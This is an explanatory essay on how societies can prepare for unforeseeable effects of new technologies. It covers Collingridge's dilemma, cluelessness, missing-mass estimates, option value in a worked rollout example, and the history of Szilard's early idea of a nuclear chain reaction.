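# Preparing for the consequences of technology that nobody can foresee

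## Forecasting, anticipating and preparing

New technologies often have effects that nobody planned or forecast. The car gave people cheap travel, but over the following decades it also brought smog, lead pollution from petrol, and cities that depend on oil. Since at least the 1970s, engineers, regulators and philosophers have argued over what a society should do when it cannot predict a technology's effects. Some conclude that it should stop relying on forecasts and build general preparedness through monitoring, reserves, trained people and legal powers. Others conclude that protective work is pointless, or at least premature, until somebody can identify the danger.

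The two camps often misunderstand each other, partly because people use words like "anticipation" and "unintended" in incompatible senses. The example of a fire brigade helps to distinguish these senses. A brigade works all year against fires it cannot predict individually, and few people think its work pointless.

### The vocabulary of a fire brigade

A *prediction* or *forecast* is a statement of what will happen, or how probable it is, that somebody can later score right or wrong. A fire brigade can use its records to forecast roughly how many house fires a city will have next year, but not which houses will burn. In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews distinguishes a prediction, which identifies the most likely future, from a forecast, which puts a date on it, but the difference matters little to the dispute.

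*Anticipation* means building and practising the ability to respond to several possible developments without predicting which will occur. A fire brigade anticipates when it drills for a tower-block fire one week and a chemical spill the next. The OECD's *Anticipatory innovation*, a guide for governments, uses the word in much this sense, which it takes from the political scientist David Guston. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe the same usage among advocates of "responsible innovation", a movement in research policy. In the older literature on risk, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky used "anticipation" to mean nearly the opposite, trying to predict particular dangers and prevent them.

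*Preparedness* consists of capacities that people put in place before a harm occurs and that limit it when it does. In firefighting, these include engines, hydrants, trained crews and the legal power to break down a door. Some capacities are *general measures*, which help against many different harms, including some that nobody has listed. Breathing apparatus, for example, protects a firefighter from the smoke of plastics that did not exist when the brigade bought it. Specific measures require someone to identify the danger first. The British government's *National co-ordination and advisory framework for England (accessible version)* (2026) includes both kinds. It covers mutual aid, under which fire services support one another in major incidents of any kind, and announces new specialist advisers on wildfires and on marauding terrorist attacks.

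*Precaution* restricts or delays an activity before anyone has shown that it causes harm, as when a city forbids a new kind of wall panel because it might burn. The best-known statement of the idea is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which the United Nations' members agreed in 1992. Read and O'Riordan explain in *The precautionary principle under fire* that it lets governments act without waiting for proof, at the risk of some false alarms. However, the text applies only where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", so somebody must already have pointed to a threat, even if full certainty isn't required.

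If the fire brigade arrives late and half a street burns down, the town needs *resilience*, the capacity of a system to absorb a shock, recover and keep its main functions. The UN General Assembly's *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* defines it similarly but adds that recovery must be timely and efficient. A town that within a week rehouses the families who lost their homes is resilient whether or not anyone foresaw the fire.

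A *reversible decision* is one that people can undo cheaply and quickly if it proves mistaken. A fire brigade that rents a garage for a spare engine can give it up the next year, whereas building a new station commits the brigade for decades. An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a specified safety measure if a specific sign of danger appears, such as closing a heath to visitors when the grass dries past a certain point.

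The fire brigade example has a limit, because people may not even know what kind of harm a new technology could do. Nobody can predict when or where a fire will break out, but everyone knows what fire is, and brigades have long records of how often fires happen and how much damage they do.

### Unintended, unforeseen, unforeseeable

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton set the terms for studying such effects in a 1936 article, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". He focused mainly on organised action, which usually has a stated purpose and procedure, and asked why it so often produces results that its planners did not expect. His explanations included ignorance and error. Merton also described people who want the intended result so badly that they never consider other effects, and people whose basic values stop them from weighing consequences at all. He added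 that some public predictions fail because people hear them and change what they do.

Several of those causes are avoidable failings. An effect that planners missed through haste or wishful thinking was *unforeseen*, but it was *unforeseeable* only if nobody could have expected it given what was then known. Historians can often establish from letters and minutes that an effect was unforeseen. Showing that it was unforeseeable is harder, because it requires an argument about what people at the time could have found out had they looked. If the effect was harmful, whoever caused it has an interest in showing that it was unforeseeable.

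An *unintended* consequence is one that was not the aim of an action, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Andrews gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller and tells the patient not to drive because it causes drowsiness. The doctor does not want the drowsiness but fully expects it.

In 1936 Merton wrote only of "unanticipated" consequences. In his later and much more widely read book, *Social Theory and Social Structure*, he treated "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms, and most social scientists followed him. By the mid-2010s a Google Scholar search returned about 110,000 results for "unintended consequences" and 15,100 for "unanticipated consequences". Critics object that treating the words as synonyms hides choices to accept consequences that were foreseen. In 2010, for example, official statistics showed 118 boys born in China for every 100 girls. Scholars often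 list the shortage of girls among the unintended consequences of the one-child policy, which suggests that the government did not foresee it. Nobody wanted the shortage, but the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh reported in 2008 that officials had foreseen it, kept it out of public debate and gone ahead with the policy.

*Unintended by Design*, a paper on the politics of the phrase "unintended consequences", makes a similar complaint about technology design, where people use the phrase to dismiss ethical and political concerns. A company that calls a harm unintended encourages listeners to think it was unforeseeable, but a company can foresee a harm without intending it. The dispute about preparedness concerns effects that nobody could have forecast in useful detail. A side effect that a firm expected but kept quiet about raises questions of honesty and blame, and better forecasting would not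 have prevented it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for a technology's unforeseeable effects to appear and then correcting the technology often fails, for reasons the British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid harmful effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but know too little to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling).

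Collingridge's own example was the car. As the philosopher Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, manufacturers in 1908 could easily have altered how cars were built and used, but nobody could accurately predict what cars would do to the air or to social life. Today everyone can see the effects, but change is hard. Collingridge attributed this difficulty to what he called entrenchment, in which other technologies develop around the first one, so changing it means changing many others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on environmental and safety hazards, stresses a political cause as well. By the time the harm is clear, the technology has owners, workers and customers who want it to continue.

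Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, find that Collingridge's dilemma rests on three assumptions, about time, about knowledge and about who holds the power to steer. They note that Collingridge was never very specific about what counts as "early" and "late". Croy makes a related point by asking whether the electric car was new in 1990 if the car was new in 1908. Nobody could list all the electric car's effects, but people could surely forecast them far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. Croy thinks that for most technologies, what people know lies somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late.

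The record of regulation is also evidence against the bleakest reading. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, rich democracies have had considerable success in limiting technological hazards since Collingridge wrote, most of it with hazards whose physical workings scientists already understood. A new machine may have familiar fuel, fumes and waste, because "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Regulators still tended to act late. Governments did make manufacturers clean up cars, but only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. By this reasoning, even the example of 1908 looks a little less clear than Collingridge made it, because an engineer of the time could know that a petrol engine gives off fumes, although nobody could know how many engines there would be.

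According to the same article, risks have been harder to manage when the mechanism of harm is newly discovered, when the risk depends heavily on how people and governments respond to an innovation, or when the technology is a broad, loosely defined capability with many uses. The dilemma still largely applies in these cases.

### Two arguments from one premise

Collingridge wrote that the future development of a technology "cannot be foreseen in any detail", a sentence Liebert and Schmidt highlight in their analysis. People have drawn opposite conclusions from such premises, and some have used them to argue for preparedness.

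1. Nobody can forecast the specific effects of a new technology well enough to act on the forecast.
2. Some measures limit many different harms, including harms that nobody has listed.
3. People can choose those measures, and decide how much to spend on them, without forecasting the harms. *(This is the disputed step.)*
4. Therefore preparedness can replace forecasting.

People who make this argument usually leave the third step unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Knowing that general measures exist is not enough to choose among them.

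The argument for waiting has the same first step.

1. Nobody can forecast the specific effects of a new technology well enough to act on the forecast.
2. Nobody can guard against a harm that they cannot name. *(This is the disputed step.)*
3. Therefore any precautionary work done now is guesswork, with a certain cost and no known benefit.
4. Therefore precautionary work is premature until somebody can name a specific harm.

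"Precautionary work" is broad here. It takes in monitoring and reserves as well as bans and delays.

The two arguments cannot both be sound, because if some measures limit harms that nobody has listed, then people can guard against a harm they cannot name. But both arguments could fail. The disputed step in each would be false if general measures exist but nobody can choose sensibly among them without some sort of forecast. The shared premise might also be false of a given technology, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* suggests that it is false wherever the physical mechanism of harm is familiar.

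Whether people can prepare for a harm depends largely on how precisely they must identify it beforehand. A fire brigade can justify buying a fire engine without knowing which house will burn next, because it knows to expect fires. A defender of waiting can reply that fire is an unusually easy case. When the harm from a technology might be chemical, financial or political, people may know only that something bad could happen, which is too vague to tell them what equipment to build.

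Andrews grants that waiting also has a practical merit. Most tools that societies use against unwelcome effects are reactive. A lawsuit for damages, for instance, typically requires evidence of harm. Because such tools rest on evidence, they are less likely to waste money on worries that come to nothing. Andrews nevertheless finds them morally and intellectually unsatisfying, and Collingridge's dilemma adds the concern that the technology may become entrenched while everyone waits for the evidence. That is a drawback of waiting, but it does not show that anything useful could be done in the meantime.

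### How much forecasting preparedness needs

The disputed step in the argument for preparedness has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that people can prepare without any forecast. The weak version is that they can prepare with a much rougher forecast, perhaps of the broad kind of harm or of how large and frequent it might be. If only the weak version is true, preparedness reduces the need for forecasts but doesn't replace them.

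Collingridge came close to the strong claim. His remedy for the dilemma was to favour decisions that are easy to correct, and he held that one can judge a system's flexibility by inspecting the system, with "no information about how the system will actually interact with its environment being needed". Croy answers that flexibility costs money, so a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. Mistakes will happen, but they may be trivial or rare, and only some prediction of their severity can justify spending a lot. Someone in 1908 who could not imagine that cars would pollute the air could not have judged how much to spend on monitoring exhaust fumes. The objection is strongest against expensive measures, because almost any guess about future harm will justify a measure that costs almost nothing.

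Official practice fits the weak claim better than the strong one. According to UNDRR's *Preparedness* (2017), an entry in the United Nations' glossary of disaster terms, preparedness rests on "a sound analysis of disaster risks" and deals with likely, imminent or current disasters. English fire services work the same way. Nottinghamshire Fire and Rescue Service cites a 2018 national framework that requires every fire authority to identify and assess the full range of foreseeable risks. These documents describe how people prepare in fields where they have generations of experience, so they don't show whether anyone could prepare well with less.

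Some forecasts are rougher than others, and the rough ones may fail just when people need them. The OECD quotes Pierre Wack, who developed scenario planning at the oil company Shell, as saying that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually right. People come to trust them, and then they miss the major shifts that make a whole strategy obsolete. A fire brigade that sized its fleet for the average year would be short of engines in the worst one. Supporters of preparedness can fairly cite this as a reason to hold more in reserve than a forecast would indicate, though how much more depends on the size of the shock.

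A general measure can also turn out to be the wrong one. Water puts out most fires but spreads the flames when poured on burning oil, so even a fire brigade's most versatile tool requires some idea of what is burning. But a very rough idea may be available for almost any technology. Genus and Stirling suggest, in their reading of Collingridge, that to avoid big mistakes people may need knowledge only about a class of similar decisions, which they can have before they know how the particular technology will work. An example is "Widely used technologies tend to do some serious and unexpected harm within a few decades." This is also a forecast, since later generations can check whether it was right, so anyone who defends preparedness by citing past surprises has given up the strong claim for the weak one. A defender of waiting will ask what anyone should buy on the basis of such a vague forecast.

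## Whether a harm nobody can name gives a reason to act

A new chemical might cause a disease that nobody has thought of, but it might also cure one. Someone who favors waiting can use that symmetry to argue that a vague forecast doesn't justify any precautions. According to this argument, if people know nothing about a technology's unforeseen effects, the good and bad ones cancel out, so a sensible person decides based only on the effects that somebody can name.

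Some philosophers accept a version of the argument that a harm nobody can name gives no reason to act, at least for everyday choices. The argument is weaker for new technologies, and weakest when used against measures that let people change course later.

### Whether unknown effects cancel out

Philosophers call this problem "cluelessness". Much of the debate goes back to James Lenman's 2000 article against consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, he argues that many acts affect which people are born, and those people's lives affect others in turn, indefinitely, so the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total.

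In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves shows that a trivial act can have far-reaching effects. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child it is. Everything that child later does then counts among the effects of helping. Such effects do not in fact cancel out. When many independent effects each push a total up or down, the total tends to drift further from zero in proportion to the square root of the number of effects. If 100 effects are each equally likely to be worth plus or minus 1, the total will be about 8 points from zero on average. With 10,000 effects it will be about 80.

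But Greaves argues that unforeseeable consequences do cancel out in expectation. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which failing to help her does, so together they favour neither choice. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply to Lenman that borrows his title, likewise holds that enormous unforeseeable stakes do not overturn ordinary judgements about expected value.

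This reasoning depends on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when there is no more evidence for one than for another. Lenman and many others reject the rule because its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Greaves gives the example of a book drawn from an unfamiliar shelf. The probability that its cover is red is a half if the options are red and not red, but a tenth if they are ten different colours. Similarly, the probability that a new technology does serious harm is 50% if the options are harm and no harm, but 75% if they are chemical harm, financial harm, political harm and none. So total ignorance gives no usable probability of harm. This problem also affects the dispute between the economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander about uncertainty and AI. Greaves defends indifference only in restricted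 cases, such as the old lady's, where every story has an exact mirror image.

The possible effects of new technologies rarely mirror each other this way. Greaves calls the old lady's case "simple" cluelessness. In "complex" cluelessness, people have some reasons to think one option will have better unforeseeable effects, some reasons to think the other will, and no clear way to weigh them up. Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Neither side's arguments are conclusive, but one side's may still be stronger.

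A new technology in wide use seems more like the bed nets example than the old lady example. People may find valuable uses for it that its makers never planned, but it may also disturb ecosystems and institutions that developed without it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. If so, cancellation may be unreliable even for everyday choices.

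Even if the possible benefits and harms were perfectly symmetrical, their cancelling out would be a poor argument for waiting. Suppose the unforeseen effects of a product are equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, so their expected value is zero. If the maker can withdraw the product without loss at the first sign of trouble, it gets 100 when the effects are good and 0 when they are bad. The expected value rises to 50, although nobody has learned anything in advance about the effects. The cancellation argument leaves out this gain because it compares only fixed courses of action.

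### Whether being able to respond is always good

The ability to respond can have bad effects that nobody foresees. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, starts from the fact that people cannot conceive of many of the futures that matter. Any comparison between two strategies has to include those futures, and DiGiovanni argues that nobody can weigh them precisely enough to say which strategy is better overall.

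The objection extends to capacity-building, which means putting one's successors in a better position to act, for instance by saving money or doing research. Someone who saves for future emergencies may lead others to do the same, and they may then fail to pay for something urgent that would have worked. Preparedness has similar risks. For example, a government that gains emergency powers against unknown dangers may use them against its opponents.

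These arguments concern people who want to improve the welfare of everyone, everywhere, for all time. A health ministry that wants fewer deaths from a new product over the next thirty years has a much narrower aim, and most of the remote possibilities that trouble DiGiovanni make no difference to it. It is hard to say how narrow an aim must be before people can trust their judgement. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a reply to DiGiovanni, argues that nobody has said where trusting a best guess should give way to suspending judgement. For the more modest aims of most regulators and firms, DiGiovanni's objection is a reason to check preparedness measures for side effects, but it falls well short of showing that the measures are worthless.

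### Estimating the chance of a surprise

Keeping the ability to change course usually requires giving something up, so the likelihood of a surprise matters. People can sometimes estimate that likelihood without any idea of what the surprise will be.

Statisticians know the problem from field biology, where a naturalist in unfamiliar country records each animal she sees and wants to know the chance that the next one will belong to a species not yet on her list. In *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992), Zabell traces one answer to the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who in 1838 proposed adding an extra category for "new species not yet observed". If the naturalist knew of 20 species beforehand and has seen 200 animals, De Morgan's rule gives the extra category a probability of 1 in 221, or about 0.5%. The rule gives the same probability whether the 200 sightings were nearly all crows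 or included dozens of rarities.

While breaking codes during the Second World War, Alan Turing found a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. His assistant I. J. Good published on the method in 1953. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) gives the Good–Turing estimate as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If a railway has logged 200 accidents, and 14 kinds appear only once, the chance that the next accident will be of a new kind is about 14/200, or 7%.

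This works because comparing the next accident with the 200 in the log is nearly the same as comparing a randomly chosen logged accident with the other 199. Fourteen of the 200 are the only ones of their kind, so a randomly chosen one has a 14 in 200 chance of matching none of the others. The next accident has about the same chance of being new.

The 7% estimate is rough. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its average squared error can be as large as about 0.61 divided by the number of observations. For 200 accidents, that means a typical error of up to 5.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate.

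The result also depends on how finely the railway sorts its accidents. If it counts every accident as its own kind, all 200 kinds appear once and the estimate is 100%. If it puts everything under "accident", the estimate is zero. Pal and colleagues found a similar effect when they used a related measure to estimate how much of what a machine-learning system encounters in use was rare or missing in its data. Sorting recordings of people's movements from body-worn sensors by activity gave 14 kinds. Sorting them by sensor tilt and intensity of movement as well gave 78, and the estimated share of poorly covered situations rose. Neither way of sorting is simply correct. A railway should probably put two accidents in the same category if the same precaution would have helped against both, but judging that already requires some thought about how to respond.

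The method fails for a technology with no track record. The formula gives zero divided by zero before the first accident and 100% after the first. A short record isn't much better, because the estimate assumes that future accidents will arise under the same conditions as past ones. A few hundred prototypes used by trained staff are poor evidence about ten million copies in people's homes. De Morgan's rule gives a number before anyone has observed anything, but Zabell's version of the rule shows that this number comes from the weight someone chose to give the extra category.

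One could count how often earlier technologies caused a kind of harm that nobody had seen before. This would provide some evidence, but the result would depend largely on which technologies were chosen and how their harms were classified. Even a good estimate of how often new kinds of harm occur would not show how severe the next one will be. The next new kind of railway accident, for example, might be as serious as a derailment or as minor as a passenger's scarf getting caught in a door.

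### Leaving room for the unknown

Decision theorists usually set out a choice as a table, with a row for each option and a column for each way the world might turn out. This method assumes that the decision-maker can list all the columns. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) examine what to do when she can't. They suggest that if she suspects she has missed something, she can add a *catch-all*, a column headed "??" for the possibilities she can't describe, and give it a probability and a value like any other.

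Steele and Stefánsson's main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might judge it worth doing in every situation she can describe and still decide against it, because she expects the "??" column, which covers the situations she can't describe, to be bad enough to outweigh the rest. They say she may base this expectation on the unforeseen disruption that major technological changes have brought to natural and social systems before. They compare her to a driver who cannot see the potholes in a road but can still drive defensively.

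The economists Karni and Vierø developed a mathematical theory of choices that may have unknown consequences in *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014). They imagine two medicines for the same condition, one long in use and the other new and more effective in tests. Each may succeed or fail, so there are four possible combinations. If each medicine also has a third possible result, "none of the above", to cover unknown long-term side effects, there are nine. Karni and Vierø then give the unknown consequence its own value, which reflects whether the patient finds the prospect frightening or exciting. Two patients who agree on every probability may therefore choose different medicines.

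Steele and Stefánsson object to the view that the value of the unknown depends mainly on how much someone likes surprises. People often use evidence to judge vaguely described possibilities, as when a cyclist allows for "some unusual road incident". The disagreement matters for public decisions. If a regulator holds back a medicine, her personal dislike of surprises gives the patient no reason to agree with her, but a record of late-appearing side effects in similar medicines would give anyone a reason.

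The record of technological surprises is less one-sided than the geoengineering example suggests. Steele and Stefánsson also mention the engineers who linked house-sized computers in the late 1960s. Most people at the time could not have foreseen that this work would lead to pocket computers with access to most of human knowledge. Histories of technology may also dwell more on unpleasant surprises than pleasant ones. So the past gives some reason to enter a loss in the "??" column, but the size of that loss is very unclear.

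Waiting may not reduce our ignorance, so someone who postpones all protection until it shrinks may wait a long time. Karni and Vierø point out that some discoveries reduce people's sense of how much they don't know, as when explorers filled in the map of the Earth, while others increase it. The discovery of the structure of DNA answered old questions and opened up many new ones.

### A choice between two rollouts

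An example with invented numbers shows how much a decision-maker needs to know. A company is launching a new technology, and nobody knows what could go wrong with it. The company can launch it in an irreversible form, which is slightly more profitable, or in a reversible form, which it can withdraw if something goes wrong.

| | No serious harm | Harm, caught in time | Harm, not caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
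| Irreversible rollout | 100 | −400 | −400 |
| Reversible rollout | 90 | −50 | −400 |

Let *p* be the probability that the technology does serious harm, and *d* the probability that people catch the harm in time if it occurs. The expected values are:

- Irreversible: 100(1 − *p*) − 400*p* = 100 − 500*p*
- Reversible: 90(1 − *p*) − 50*pd* − 400*p*(1 − *d*) = 90 − 490*p* + 350*pd*

The reversible rollout is better when the probability of harm, *p*, is greater than 1/(1 + 35*d*), where *d* is the chance that people catch the harm in time. If they are certain to catch it in time (*d* = 1), the threshold is 2.8%. If they have a one-in-five chance (*d* = 0.2), the threshold is 12.5%. If they will never catch it in time (*d* = 0), the reversible rollout is never better, because the company has paid for an ability to withdraw that it will not use before the harm is done.

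The calculation is the same whether the harm is a cancer or a banking crisis, so in this example the company can guard against a harm it cannot name. But it still has to estimate roughly how likely serious harm is, how bad it would be and how likely someone is to notice it in time, so the strong claim for preparedness, that people can do without any forecast, is false. This is close to Croy's objection to Collingridge, that only a prediction about mistakes can show how much flexibility is worth having.

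A range of probabilities can be enough to decide. Suppose the company can say only that *p* is between 5% and 30%. If *d* is 0.6, the threshold is about 4.5%, so the reversible rollout is better at every probability in the range. If *d* is 0.2, the threshold of 12.5% falls inside the range, and the calculation doesn't settle which rollout is better. Greaves considers a rule under which an option is permissible unless some other option does better on every probability the person takes seriously. Under that rule, the irreversible rollout is impermissible when *d* is 0.6, and both are permissible when *d* is 0.2.

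People can also learn something about these quantities from the technology itself. In *Precaution and Ethics*, a report for a Swiss government committee on biotechnology, Munthe (2017) argues that limited foresight itself creates a need for care. He compares biotechnologies by features such as the complexity of the system they interfere with, how widely their effects may spread, how long those effects may last, and whether the outcome is reversible. A gene drive, which can spread a genetic change through an entire wild population, scores badly on most of these before anyone has named a particular harm.

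The chance of catching the harm, *d*, may be the hardest number to estimate. Designers build monitoring systems to detect the problems they thought of, so these systems are most likely to miss the harms that nobody thought of. A company that estimated *d* from its experience with familiar faults would probably set it too high.

The table leaves out the choice of not launching, which is worth 0. The irreversible rollout is better than not launching only if *p* is below 20%. The reversible one is better up to about 64% if harm is certain to be detected. Preparedness can therefore make a technology worth trying when it would otherwise be too dangerous, which makes it useful to people who want more innovation as well as to those who want less.

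### Paying to keep options open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a general version of this reasoning in 1974. They considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore, when people might still learn more about its worth. Developing the land now means giving up the chance to use that later knowledge. Arrow and Fisher showed that this loss counts against developing now, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. Economists call the value of keeping that chance *option value*.

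In the rollout example, the option to withdraw adds 350*pd* to the expected value, or 28 points if *p* is 10% and *d* is 0.8. In return, the company gives up 10 points whenever the technology proves harmless, an expected loss of 9, so it gains 19 overall. The option becomes worthless as *d* falls towards zero, and it is useful only if people expect to learn something while they can still act on it.

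Collingridge's advice to favour decisions that are easy to correct rests on the same logic. An electricity company that follows it might build several small power stations instead of one huge one, since it can cancel the later ones if demand turns out lower than expected. Collingridge also claims that one can judge a system's flexibility simply by inspecting it. It is plausible that inspection can show whether the company is able to cancel, but much less plausible that it can show whether anyone will notice in time that the company should.

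Option value doesn't always favour holding a technology back. Refusing a new medicine may be irreversible for the patients who die without it. This point is a large part of Wildavsky's argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988), the best-known case for relying on resilience. He argued that when people are very uncertain about what will go wrong, most of their effort to predict and prevent particular harms goes into dangers that never occur, while general resources such as wealth, knowledge and adaptable organisations help with whatever does go wrong.

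Wildavsky also thought that people learn what is safe largely by trying things and correcting the errors. A rule that forbids any trial until someone has proved it safe prevents that learning, along with any safety the new technology would have brought. He still favoured prevention where people understood a danger well and had good reason to expect it. His argument strongly supports general preparedness, but gives less support to restrictions on a technology, which he thought people were too ready to impose.

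Trial and error works only if somebody survives the error and can correct it. In a 2002 article, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people therefore cannot rely on it for existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's potential. Humanity could not recover from the first failure, so he concluded that people must foresee new kinds of threat and be willing to act before any harm has occurred.

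Suppose, in the rollout example, that the loss from harm not caught in time is 40,000 instead of 400. With a one-in-five chance of catching it, even the reversible rollout is now worse than doing nothing once the probability of harm exceeds about 0.3%. With certain detection the threshold is still 64%, because the larger loss never happens. So the worse the possible outcome, the less a merely decent chance of catching it is worth. Wildavsky and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to, because Wildavsky's advice concerns errors people can recover from. Neither settles which unknown errors those are, which is difficult to decide and also requires a forecast.

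### When preparedness can work

Preparing for a harm that nobody has named can work only if people detect it in time. They need to monitor broad indicators such as deaths, hospital admissions and crop yields, as well as the specific faults that engineers expect. This works best for harms that appear quickly and in large numbers. If a product slightly raises the risk of a common cancer thirty years later, the extra cases may never stand out from the usual number.

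Detecting a harm is useful only if there is some way to recover from it. The company in the example can withdraw its product, but it can't remove a substance that has already spread through groundwater. Recovery can also become harder as a technology becomes entrenched, so anyone who relies on being able to reverse a decision has to keep checking that they still can.

The response must also work against many different harms. Withdrawing a product meets this requirement because it removes the cause, whatever the mechanism, provided the damage stops when the use stops. A stockpile of one antidote is too specific. Some measures fall in between, such as hospital beds, which help with most injuries and infections but not with a banking crisis. Some AI developers similarly plan by capability, preparing for what a system could do without trying to predict each misuse.

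Finally, the expense of a precaution and the benefits people give up for it must be tolerable. In the example, the reversible version gives up only 10 points out of 100. If it were worth only 60 when nothing went wrong, it would be the better choice only when the probability of harm exceeded about 10%, even if detection were certain. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the threshold would be about 36%, and at that level the company would do better not to launch at all.

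## Nuclear energy and the experts who could not foresee its use

In the 1930s physicists knew that atomic nuclei hold enormous energy, but not whether anyone could release it in useful amounts. Letters, patents and journal reports from the time record what some of them expected, so the case is a fairly good test of who could have foreseen nuclear energy's use. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi later used it to argue that nobody can direct science by its expected uses.

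### Rutherford's reasons

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science how physicists were turning one element into another. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), *Nature*'s account of the meeting, he warned people who hoped to get power this way that "such expectations are the merest moonshine".

Rutherford had good grounds for the remark, though people often cite it as an expert's blunder. Physicists in his laboratory had recently split light atoms such as lithium with a beam of protons. Protons and nuclei repel each other because both carry a positive charge, so only a few of the protons hit their target, and each hit affected only one nucleus. The machine consumed far more energy than the reactions released. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) compares drawing power from these reactions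 to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Rutherford also had exaggerated newspaper claims to correct. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* quotes one newspaper that expected the splitting of the atom to multiply the world's electrical power by 160.

But Rutherford also said that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercially valuable scale. This forecast covered every method anyone might find, though his evidence concerned proton beams. *Nature*'s account of the same meeting mentions a promising alternative, the neutron, and predicts that it will become a very powerful research tool.

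### What Szilard knew

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany that spring, read about the speech in London. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalls that the idea of a nuclear chain reaction came to him as he crossed Southampton Row. The date is uncertain. In *A Point of View*, the historian Lisa Jardine notes that one version of his story puts the idea on 12 September and the other in early October. She finds October more plausible.

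Szilard's idea relied on the neutron, which physicists had discovered only in 1932. It has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could produce four, and so on. With no losses, 80 doublings would turn one neutron into about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard also saw that the lump of material had to exceed a certain size, now called the critical mass, or too many neutrons would escape through its surface. He had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, so he had some idea of what a chain reaction could lead to.

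Szilard did not know whether any element behaved this way. His first candidate was beryllium, because published figures suggested that its nucleus was close to falling apart. One of those figures, the mass of helium, was wrong, and beryllium is stable. He then proposed to test all 92 elements and asked Chaim Weizmann, a chemist and the leader of the Zionist movement, for £2,000 to pay for the tests. Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed.

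Szilard also had the wrong mechanism in mind. In Grace's 2014 *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian of nuclear secrecy explains that physicists expected a nucleus to lose a proton or a neutron, not to break in two. By 1935 Enrico Fermi had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found puzzling radioactive products, without realising that he had split the atom. On his blog, Restricted Data, Wellerstein names the chemist Ida Noddack as an exception to the general failure to understand Fermi's results. Almost nobody foresaw fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus, but it is hard to call it unforeseeable when the evidence was available for years before physicists understood it.

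Szilard recorded his memories around 1960, and people tend to embellish such stories after the event. But a letter he wrote on 17 March 1934, which survives in his correspondence with Britain's General Electric Company (1934), supports his account. Szilard sent the company's Sir Hugo Hirst some pages of Wells and conceded that "all this is moonshine", but he suspected that novelists might forecast the industrial uses of physics better than scientists could. He wrote that physicists had conclusive arguments against producing atomic power with present methods, and he wondered whether they were missing the point.

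### Acting on half a forecast

Szilard began filing British patent applications that same month. He later said he believed that a working chain reaction could set off violent explosions, and that under British law only a patent assigned to the government could stay secret. So he assigned his patent to the Admiralty, the department in charge of the navy. The Patent Office accepted it in 1936 and did not publish it until 1949.

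Little in the patent was worth keeping secret. Restricted Data describes it as definitely not a bomb and not really a reactor. In one of Szilard's schemes, a carbon nucleus would absorb a bound pair of neutrons and release a single one. A beryllium nucleus would then absorb that neutron and release another pair. Each reaction would set off only one more, so the process could not grow. In another, beryllium would release two neutrons for each one it absorbed, but that reaction uses up energy. An early draft mentioned uranium and thorium, which was closer to the truth, but Szilard cut the passage.

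Historians disagree about what Szilard wanted his patent to achieve. Wellerstein thinks he hoped it would interest the British authorities in funding research. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a study of Szilard that Katja Grace wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. According to the summary, the patent neither kept the technology secret nor drew the military's attention to it. The patent also damaged his reputation. *Physics Today* (1976) reports that British colleagues suspected him of wanting money.

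On 21 December 1938, after years without finding a suitable element, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard heard the news in January and telegraphed the Admiralty to cancel his letter.

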